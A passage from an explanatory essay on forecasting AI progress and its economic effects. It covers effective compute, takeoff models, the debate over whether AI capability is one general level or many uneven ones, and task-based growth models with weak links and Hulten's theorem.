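An index records only what has already happened, so many researchers prefer to forecast by tracking the inputs to AI, because companies announce their data centres years ahead. The obvious input is *compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model. Compute alone leaves out a lot, because better training methods achieve more with the same number of calculations.

*Effective compute* is the amount of computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If this year's methods need only a sixth of the compute that last year's needed to reach the same capability, each calculation now counts as six of last year's.

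That factor of six is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, who studied three families of LLaMA models. The models in each family share a training recipe and differ in size, so any gain within a family should come from compute alone. On average, ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.39 on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then estimated that the best models had been gaining about 0.30 a year beyond what their extra compute could explain, and credited this to better methods. Getting another 0.30 from compute would take about six times as much, so the estimate treats a year of better methods as equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute.

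The total rise at the frontier was 0.55 a year, so better methods accounted for somewhat more than half. This split is very uncertain. Based on the two older LLaMA families, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four or five a year, while the newest family gives a factor of twenty. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to a factor of fifty.

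The OECD paper on AI trajectories to 2030 estimates that leading models' computing power has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010. If algorithmic efficiency also grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows about 24 times a year. The best-known takeoff forecasts rely on growth rates like this.

### Davidson's ladder of tasks

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used effective compute to forecast takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to go from AI that does a noticeable part of people's work to AI that can do all of it.

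Davidson started with all the cognitive tasks in the economy, meaning work that does not need a body, and weighted them by their economic value in 2020. He assumed that AI could readily take over each task once effective compute reached a certain threshold. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within about a year. Ordering the tasks by threshold gives a scale, and the effective compute of the largest training run determines how far along it AI has moved. The model measures takeoff speed by the time AI takes to get from 20% of the tasks to 100%.

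The amount of compute needed to train AI capable of full automation mostly determines when it arrives. Davidson's best guess was about 10^36 calculations using 2020 algorithms. He drew on earlier work by Ajeya Cotra, who had compared AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. How long takeoff lasts depends more on the gap between the compute needed for 20% automation and for full automation. He guessed that full automation needs about ten thousand times more effective compute.

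With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, a ten-thousandfold gap takes about 2.9 years to cross. A hundredfold gap would take about a year and a half, and a millionfold gap more than four years. Davidson's central estimate was also about three years, but he used a simulation in which the growth rate changes. In it, investors spend more as AI begins to earn money, and AI takes over some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Both effects speed up growth until money and chips run short.

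The size of the gap is the weakest part of the forecast. Nobody can yet observe an AI that can do every task, so Davidson relied on indirect evidence, such as how ability varies with brain size across species. People who think one general skill underlies nearly all office work would expect a narrow gap, with AI going from doing little to doing everything in months, while those who think the last few tasks need very different abilities would expect a wide one.

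Davidson's model is a hybrid. It divides work into tasks, as economists do, so it can describe an economy in which AI does 40% of the work. But it gives AI a single level of capability, and tasks differ only in how high that level must be for AI to do them. Legal research might be automated before or after accounting, but a company cannot automate accounting first by concentrating on it. Any advance in algorithms raises the same level of capability for every task.

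The history of reasoning models casts some doubt on this assumption. If the new training helped mathematics and programming much more than other work, then it multiplied effective compute by a large factor for some tasks and a small one for others, so effective compute was not a single quantity. A defender of the ladder could say that tasks whose answers are hard to check have higher thresholds, but this preserves the ranking only if the thresholds stay fixed while researchers invent new ways of training. Data cause a similar problem. Davidson leaves physical work out of his 20% and 100% figures, which sets robots aside, but some office work also leaves few records for a model to learn from.

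### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI published an economic model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in March 2025. It combines Davidson's main idea, that effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, with a standard theory of economic growth. The main change is that GATE calculates how much investment in AI would be best for society, given that automation raises output and that building chip factories quickly costs extra. Running AI after training also requires chips, so AI may be able to do a task even when there are too few chips for it to do all of that work.

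Unlike a survey of experts, GATE calculates dates from guesses that users enter, including the effective compute needed for full automation. These dates assume that the world invests in AI at the level the model calculates to be best, which at the original settings was many times more than anyone was investing in 2025. GATE is therefore better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting dates. For instance, it can show whether a wider gap between easy and hard tasks delays growth more than expensive chips do.

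The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model gives dates and focuses on AI research, the work that matters most to people worried about a sudden takeoff. Its main driver is effective compute. The group relates effective compute to METR's time horizon, then asks how long the horizon must be before AI can do all of a leading company's programming.

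Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, and that the annual rise in capability corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon every four to five months. Extending the trend, they projected that models in October 2028 would be able to do tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, so the two measures may agree partly because they test similar things.

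The first major threshold in the AI Futures Model is the *automated coder*. AI reaches it when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next stage depends on what the group calls research taste, the judgement to pick experiments worth running. The model treats programming and research taste as separate abilities, so it is less purely one-dimensional than Davidson's. But both improve with effective compute, so a forecaster who knows the effective compute can still work out the level of each.

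The December 2025 version put full automation of programming several years later than the group's previous model, mainly because it assumed that partly automated research speeds up progress less. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount. These personal estimates take into account both the model and evidence it leaves out. A shift of about a year and a half in three months suggests how much the dates depend on the latest few results.

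### A scale without natural units

Critics of single-number forecasts point out that "general capability" has no natural unit. Unlike a metre or a second, which means the same thing whoever does the measuring, a point of capability means whatever the scale's designers chose.

The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, as would doubling the capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale, and gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI later set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and compares the index with an IQ test.

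The usual reply is that temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. The Celsius scale was fixed by two reference points, ice and boiling water, and people can still use it to say that one day was five degrees warmer than another. Epoch AI argues that differences on the index are meaningful even though the totals are not, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

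That reply works for the choice of zero and unit, but the equal steps also depend on the exact shape of the S-curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale and redraw every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores would be exactly the same, but the straight line of the last two years would bend upwards. So the claim that capability is rising at a constant rate depends partly on the formula. A smooth stretch of the scale cannot create or remove a sudden change of pace, so the jump that came with reasoning models is better evidence about AI than the straightness of the line on either side of it.

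Forecasters can also translate the index into measures that have units. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon, and readers can look up the score that any index level implies on a familiar benchmark. Effective compute has a unit of its own, because people can count calculations once they agree on a reference year for algorithms. This is a good reason for Davidson and GATE to base their capability scales on it.

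A forecast of takeoff needs the level at which AI can do a given job, and none of these translations identifies it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the top two models on the index and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. No one could have predicted this from the index, because its builders have never measured what score corresponds to the work of an Epoch AI employee. Someone who believes in one rising level can reasonably answer that the models are below the threshold and will pass it in time, but the scale doesn't show how far below they are.

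## The view that AI is many separate capabilities

People who see AI as many separate capabilities would rather look at each ability directly than at a single index, because they expect some abilities to arrive years before others. Some base this expectation on how engineers build software, some on how knowledge accumulates, and some on weaknesses in present training methods.

### Different systems and different rules

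Kerry and Mishra object to treating AI as one thing mainly for practical reasons. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can do different kinds of harm from a chatbot, so it needs different tests, and officials who think only of chatbots may not ask for them. A government determined to have its own large language model may also underfund machine vision, robotics and scientific modelling. Kerry and Mishra would rather countries built on industries where they are already strong, and they mention the European Union's interest in industrial automation and Canada's in farming and mining.

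Supporters of this view also point out that big AI companies keep releasing specialised models. Google DeepMind makes the general model Gemini, but also AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Alibaba has separate models for programming, mathematics, speech recognition and image generation.

Their other argument comes from biology. Animals have been able to see for some 500 million years, whereas human language is at most about 200,000 years old, and the psychologist Howard Gardner has divided human intelligence into eight kinds. Kerry and Mishra ask why a technology modelled on neurons should be any less divided. This analogy is weak, because evolution had to produce abilities one after another in living animals, while a developer can train one network on text, images and sound together. The policy argument doesn't depend on the analogy,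 since a hospital and a bank would need different rules even if they used the same model. But the policy argument is little help in forecasting when capabilities will arrive, because it would hold even if every capability improved at the same rate.

### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that AI would develop as what he called comprehensive AI services, each of which does a bounded job. A translation service, for example, turns a text in one language into a text in another. A superb translator might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Researchers who worried about superintelligence had usually imagined one *agent* instead, a system that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to pursue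 them better.

Developing AI is a collection of such jobs. Someone has to work out what a client wants, suggest a design, build and test it, watch how it performs and upgrade it. Drexler expected developers to automate these jobs bit by bit. Each step would make the next service quicker to build, including services that help build other services, so progress could accelerate without any one system rewriting its own code. Eventually the whole collection could do whatever people asked by supplying a new service whenever an existing one fell short, which Drexler counted as general intelligence.

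He did not rule out general agents, but he thought they would be harder to build than services, would add little that services could not already do, and would probably appear only after services had become superhuman. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) makes a comparison with physical abilities. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun separately.

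OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models had shown how a single technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this significantly weakened, but did not destroy, his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be too complicated. He also thought that developers would probably build general agents. Companies were providing the specialised services he had expected by adapting general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions.

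If a translator, a coding assistant and a medical adviser are all adaptations of one underlying model, an improvement to that model can help all three. In that case, a market full of specialised products would not show forecasters that the abilities behind them advance separately.

Some critics expected the abilities to merge. Hanson, an economist, quoted several of them in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), on his blog Overcoming Bias. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in vision and language, networks trained on the whole job from input to output had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power, but thought a single agent would later outperform them at most tasks. Another critic observed that if many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to combine them.

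Hanson replied with an argument from the economics of firms. Companies do some things themselves and buy others from outside, and combining two activities is worthwhile mainly when they need close coordination. Marx and many others expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, and most economists now think they were wrong. Hanson suspected that people who expect one giant AI are making a similar mistake. So far, the evidence from language models has supported Shah's view for work done in words, where one system now covers many services. Protein folding and weather forecasting still have separate models.

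### One insight or many pieces

Hanson had already argued about this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on the risks of AI, on the blog they shared. They debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of all the others, which depended on what intelligence consists of. If it comes mainly from a few deep insights into how to think, the first team to find them might leap ahead in everything, but if it comes from a vast number of small pieces of knowledge and skill, no team is likely to collect them all alone.

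Yudkowsky favoured insight. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expected a sharp break when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to redesign itself. He found a hint of such thresholds in human evolution. People and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, which he took as slight evidence that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once the last part is in place.

Hanson attributed the gap between people and chimpanzees to culture, since language let people pass on what they had learned and build up knowledge over generations. He set out his reasons for favouring accumulated content in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), on Overcoming Bias. Research on innovation finds that most economic value comes from many small improvements and that widely useful inventions are rare, and an insight into thinking in general would be the most widely useful. Most successes in AI had come when hardware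 became cheap enough for old methods, or when a team combined many small contributions, as with IBM's quiz-playing system Watson.

Hanson also appealed to Doug Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, a program Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded that the main obstacle to AI was a shortage of knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. In *Eliezer Tuesday*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quoted Lenat as writing that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet".

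Yudkowsky summarised the future he thought Hanson expected, but warned that he might have misunderstood it. In that future, there would be many AIs, each at least as good as people in its own field but none good at everything. They would trade knowledge and skills, and the economy of people and machines would grow much faster, with the benefits widely spread.

Yudkowsky thought a machine could not match people at biology research and nothing else, because a single human skill depends on many parts of the brain working together. He compared the idea to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A computer could win at chess by a specialised, inhuman method, but research requires forming hypotheses, planning far ahead and thinking abstractly, and he argued that a machine able to do those things could learn many other jobs. He also doubted that differently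 designed AIs could trade what they had learned, since nobody in 2008 could buy ready-made understanding and plug it into a new system.

Game-playing programs provided the first big test. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, as strong evidence that an AI need not repeat the work of human civilisation. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson replied that one unusually large advance should hardly change an estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should hardly change an estimate of earthquakes in general. He thought two such advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

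Language models have since supported each man on some points. They learned mostly from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions, one commenter judged that this favored Hanson. Yet a single model proved good at many jobs, much as the toaster argument implies. Yudkowsky's doubts about trade have held up less well, since developers now use the output of some models to train others.

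Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that insight would produce one general mind, while content would produce many specialists. With language models, content instead produced many abilities in one network, because most of the content came in one large body of text and the network could learn from all of it. A forecaster can therefore agree with Hanson that ability comes from content and still expect many abilities to arrive together.

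### Why abilities may stay uneven

Even a single model can do well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. This unevenness is usually called *jaggedness*, from the "jagged frontier", a phrase that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, and his co-authors coined in 2023.

In an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave several examples of AI's uneven abilities. A year earlier, the best models had answered about half of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. One of Anthropic's Claude models ran a small shop, where it chose stock, set prices and chatted with customers, but it did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

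Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), offers four reasons for expecting AI to remain uneven.

People can check some answers much more easily than others, which is why models improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. A business strategy has no automatic score and may take years to succeed or fail. Even arranging a child's summer camps is hard to score, because parents have to balance dates, friends, reviews and cost.

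Models also need information in a form they can process. A programmer can give a model an entire program as text, but one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown manages research grants through several awkward university websites with partly outdated guidance, and much of the job is knowing whom to ask for an exception. Very little of this is written down, and a system built for Georgetown might not work at another university.

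Hostile users are the next source of unevenness. A scientist using AI in her own laboratory has no reason to trick it, but some members of the public may, and military adversaries certainly will. An ability good enough for the laboratory may therefore be unusable elsewhere.

Finally, physical work affects many jobs that look like pure thought. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds parts for his experiments. A senior colleague could in principle advise him by video, but would draw on decades of handling equipment. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience giving equally good advice.

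The chemist's case also shows how training data make a model's abilities uneven. People have published vast amounts of prose and computer code but few records of what an experienced worker does when a part does not fit. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that more varied training data might even out a model's abilities, while training on checkable answers might make them more uneven.

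Ethan Mollick, in *The Shape of AI* (2025), from his newsletter One Useful Thing, adds that language models do not permanently learn from the work they do. A new employee who makes a mistake can avoid it for years afterwards, while a model can use a correction only as long as its text remains available. Companies are trying to solve this, but Mollick thinks it may be harder than they expect. Drexler had counted the same feature as an advantage. He wanted to keep learning separate from the system doing the job, because developers can test a fixed system before they release it.

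Better robots, longer records and new scoring methods could remove several of these causes. Hostile users limit where people can safely use an ability more than they limit the ability itself. Toner's argument is strongest for the next several years, when the order in which abilities arrive could decide who gains power and who loses work.

### Reverse salients

A small weakness can keep AI from doing a whole job without human help. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with careful instructions and support, reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research. It did in two days what would normally take one person about twelve years, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Although these problems caused fewer than 1% of the errors, a person still had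 to deal with them.

Mollick calls such weaknesses *reverse salients*, a term he borrows from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. A reverse salient is the part of an advancing system that lags behind. Hughes found that a single technical or social problem often stalled progress in electrical systems, and engineers then concentrated on that problem until the rest of the system could advance.

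Mollick's example from AI is slide presentations. Models could do the intellectually hard part, reading a book and picking out the main points, more than a year before they could make good slides. They made slides by writing computer code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could produce detailed pictures with legible text. Google's research tool NotebookLM could then draw each slide as a picture, and the slides became much better.

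Forecasters who extend the slow past progress of a lagging ability may date it too late, because companies concentrate on whatever is holding their products back. Language models were once weak at mathematics, but they improved rapidly after this became an obvious obstacle. However, examples like these come from problems that companies have already solved, and forecasters cannot tell from them which of the remaining problems will be solved. Some problems are also beyond the companies' control. Even if AI proposed ten times as many good drugs, doctors would still have to recruit patients for trials and wait for the results.

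### Forecasting from a list

To forecast an event by decomposition, a forecaster lists the capabilities, estimates a date for each, and states which ones the event requires together.

The choice of which capabilities to list is contentious. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list. The first uses the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning and memory. The leading theory of this kind, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, has roughly ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to work with. The second lists practical skills, which are easier to connect with jobs but far more numerous. A European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000. The third records what people use AI for, so it can only cover existing uses.

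In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues took the psychological approach to defining *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a term for AI as broadly capable as people. Their definition uses ten cognitive abilities, covering areas such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. A forecaster could apply it by estimating when AI will reach the human standard in each ability. Because the definition requires all ten, the forecast date for AGI would be the latest of these dates.

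Much of the forecast would then depend on one slowly improving ability, as the Denver model's did on reasoning, and here that ability might be memory. Mollick reports that one group of scientists who mapped AI's abilities found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory.

Uncertainty makes the third step harder. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of ten abilities has a 90% chance of reaching the human level by 2032. If the abilities arrive independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they all depend on the same advances and arrive together, it is 90%. Splitting each ability in two and giving each half a 90% chance would lower the independent figure to about 12%, though nothing about AI would have changed. A forecaster who uses a long list therefore has to say how closely its items are linked. Researchers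 try to estimate this by testing whether models' scores on different abilities rise together.

She also has to measure where each ability stands now. Morris and colleagues do this by comparing a model's score with people's scores on the same test:

distance from people = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so the formula puts different tests on a common scale. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average. The other test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles.

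| Distance from the human average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Average of the two | +0.49 | +1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of a model's distances across the tests. With only two tests, it is half the difference between the two distances. A model would score 0 if it beat people by the same margin on every test or lost to them by the same margin on every test.

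The newer model is better at both tests and less uneven. But the competition's maximum score is 15 points, which is 2.50 standard deviations above the average, and Gemini 3 Pro is already close to that. Its visual puzzle score could catch up partly because its mathematics score had little room left to rise. The two tests also use different comparison groups. Morris and colleagues treat the competition's entrants as experts, and the model's lead in mathematics would presumably be much larger against ordinary adults. They present the figures as an illustration of the method, and two tests are too few to show whether AI in general is becoming less jagged.

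### Uneven and still ahead of people

AI could still overtake people at everything, even if its abilities remain uneven. The writer Tomas Pueyo illustrated this with a drawing, which Mollick discusses, that shows an irregular AI frontier expanding past a nearly fixed human one. AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that will matter little once it runs vending machines better than any person.

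In *On Jaggedness*, Dominic Coey (2026) adds that if AI is very uneven, its average ability will be far beyond people's by the time its weakest ability matches theirs. Coey therefore considers it a mistake to think that focusing on AI's worst failures is cautious, because someone who waits for those failures to disappear will be late in noticing how capable AI has become. The two Gemini models give a small example. By the time Gemini 3 Pro passed the average person on visual puzzles, its weaker subject, it was already more than two standard deviations above the competition's entrants in mathematics.

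Toner accepts much of this. She says AI could stay jagged and still become better than people at most or all things, and that it could cause severe disruption soon. She also accepts that AI might learn to do AI research and then fix its own weaknesses, though she does not assume it will. Mollick is more doubtful. He thinks AI might never match all human abilities, because a missing function such as lasting memory could keep it from doing some work however good it became at the rest. Whether he is right depends on whether each weak ability is improving slowly or hardly at all. Pueyo's view holds only if every part of the frontier keeps advancing.

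The forecaster also has to decide which part of the frontier matters for the event in question. In mathematics, one success can be enough, because others can check a proof and use it however many attempts failed before it, whereas for a self-driving car, rare failures matter enormously. Coey imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1904 and still lose to the best human at selling business software. If AGI means matching people at everything, it would not yet have arrived, even though AI was already transforming physics.

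## The view that forecasts should count tasks, not technologies

Many economists would forecast AI's effects by listing the paid work in the economy and estimating how much of it AI could do more cheaply than a person. This avoids having to sum up the abilities of an AI that might match Einstein at physics but sell less well than a good salesman. They usually use a *task-based model*, in which firms produce output by combining many tasks and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Economists who forecast this way often expect much smaller effects than people who look at what AI can do, largely because of how they think the tasks combine.

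### From Zeira's model to weak links

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write its simplest form as

Y = A × X1^a1 × X2^a2 × … × Xn^an

Here Y is the economy's output, A is the general state of technology, and each X is the amount of one task that gets done. The weights a1 to an add up to 1 and measure how much each task matters. Each unit of a task takes one hour of labour until firms automate the task, and one unit of capital (machines, buildings and software) after that.

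If machines do tasks with a combined weight of α, output per person grows in the long run at g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. Automation speeds up growth because machines produce output that firms can invest in more machines. With g at 1.2% a year, output per person grows by 1.8% a year when machines do a third of the work and by 2.4% when they do half.

History does not fit this prediction. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, yet American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones of Stanford points out in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The prediction also implies that the share of income going to the owners of capital should have risen, but it was roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

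Economists have repaired the model in two ways. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo assumed that researchers can either automate an existing task or invent a new one. If researchers do both equally fast, machines keep doing the same fraction of the work and growth stays steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones changed how the tasks combine.

Aghion and colleagues changed the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is above one, a large enough supply of one thing can replace another altogether, as tea more or less replaces coffee. When it is below one, every task is essential, just as a restaurant with a robot cook still needs someone to wash the plates. Zeira's formula has an elasticity of exactly one, so unlimited output of any single task would make total output unlimited, whereas Aghion and colleagues chose a value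 below one.

The general formula, in the version that Jones and Tonetti (2026) use in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, is

Y = (Y1^((σ−1)/σ) + Y2^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both kinds of exponent equal −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1 / (1/Y1 + 1/Y2 + …). If an economy has two tasks, each producing 10 units, total output is 5. If a machine raises the first task to 100, total output rises to 9.1. It stays below 10 however much further the machine improves, because the second task still produces only 10. The second task is a *weak link*, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output.

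Weak links also explain why automation need not raise capital's share of income. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. As their products become cheaper, customers want only so much more of them and spend more of their money on things that have stayed expensive. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automating more tasks raises capital's share, while the falling price of what machines make lowers it. In one case, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines end up doing almost all tasks, yet people still earn about two-thirds of all income from the few they have left. Aghion and colleagues chose the pace of automation to produce this balance, and they say economists don't know enough to predict which effect would be larger in practice.

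### The moment a firm switches to a machine

Firms in these models automate a task only when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, not as soon as a machine is able to do it. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 20 insurance claims in that time, so each claim costs $1.50. A system that costs $12 an hour and checks six claims can do the work, but each claim costs $2. The insurer switches only when the system checks more than eight claims an hour.

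At the point of switching, the insurer saves almost nothing, since the two costs are equal. Jones and Tonetti prove more generally that when automation proceeds smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the system keeps improving while the clerk improves little.

They used this result to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. Growth has depended on giving machines new tasks because improving them on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little when slower-improving tasks, the weak links, limit output.

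The calculation requires the fraction of tasks firms automated in each decade, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's tasks and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

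### Free software

Jones and Tonetti also asked what would happen if AI made some tasks free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, this is 1 / (1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98 and make the country about 2% richer. Similarly, a worker who spends 2% of her time on forms gains only that 2% when the forms are automated.

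| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

In the middle column, output doubles when the first half of the economy becomes free, and also doubles when the free share rises from 90% to 95%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, so a forecaster who believes in weak links will pay more attention to those tasks than to the latest benchmark.

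The one-third row is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for all the work that people could do remotely on a computer. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free office work would raise output by about 19%. But the formula leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% with the same elasticity. Retraining would be slow and imperfect, so the actual gain is probably somewhere in between, but 19% is a low estimate for an economy that had time to adjust.

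The 2% for software is low for a similar reason. It measures what people spend on software at today's prices. If software were free, firms would also use it for work they now do in other ways, and its gains would spread beyond the original 2%. In the model, this counts as automating additional tasks, which is separate from making the existing ones free.

### How essential each task is

The results in the table depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms can respond to higher wages partly by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks are. The elasticity between tasks should therefore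 be lower than these figures.

Computers are a second piece of evidence. A chip now has tens of millions of times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would have spent so much more on it as its price collapsed that its share of income would have grown. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to about 3.0%. In an essay with the same title as his talk, Jones observes that people are not 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, because someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

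This evidence comes from machines that could do only narrow kinds of work. Whether it applies to AI depends on how many tasks AI will remain unable to do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) adds that AI can't create land or natural resources. Weak links limit how rich an economy can get, but the limit could be very high. Even if AI could never do tasks worth 5% of costs, making the other 95% free would multiply output by 3.6 at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, and by 20 at 0.5.

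*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. The two sides don't have to disagree about the technology. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they still consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable guess for the next 10 to 15 years. (How fast growth could accelerate once AI also automates research is a separate question, and Jones and Tonetti simulate it.)

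### Hulten's theorem

Most forecasters expect AI to make many tasks somewhat cheaper over the next ten years, but few of them free. In that case, *Hulten's theorem* implies that the gain for the whole economy is approximately the sum of the improvements in each task, each multiplied by the task's share of costs. For example, if AI raises productivity by 10% in tasks that account for 10% of costs, the economy becomes about 1% more productive.

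The rule is attractive because it needs no elasticity, but it is accurate only for small changes. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the other tasks unchanged, the exact gain in this example is 0.9%. If the same tasks became ten times as productive, the rule would give a gain of 26%, while the exact figure is 10%. As these tasks get cheaper, their share of costs shrinks, so further improvements matter less.

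Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this theorem to forecast AI's effect on American productivity over ten years. He multiplied four numbers, all from earlier research:

1. About 19.9% of work, measured by its share of GDP, is *exposed* to AI, meaning that language models could significantly cut the time it takes.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision at current costs. Together, the first two numbers mean that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's work.
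3. AI cuts labour costs in these tasks by 27%. This is the average of the gains in two experiments, 14% for customer service staff and 40% for professionals doing writing tasks.
4. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks, and Acemoglu counted savings only on that part.

The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7%. Over ten years, this means AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is too little to notice in the statistics.

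### Why the same formula gave ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the research and got 0.68 percentage points a year. Both forecasts concern *total factor productivity*, so they are directly comparable, and the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them to show how much the assumptions matter.

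| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
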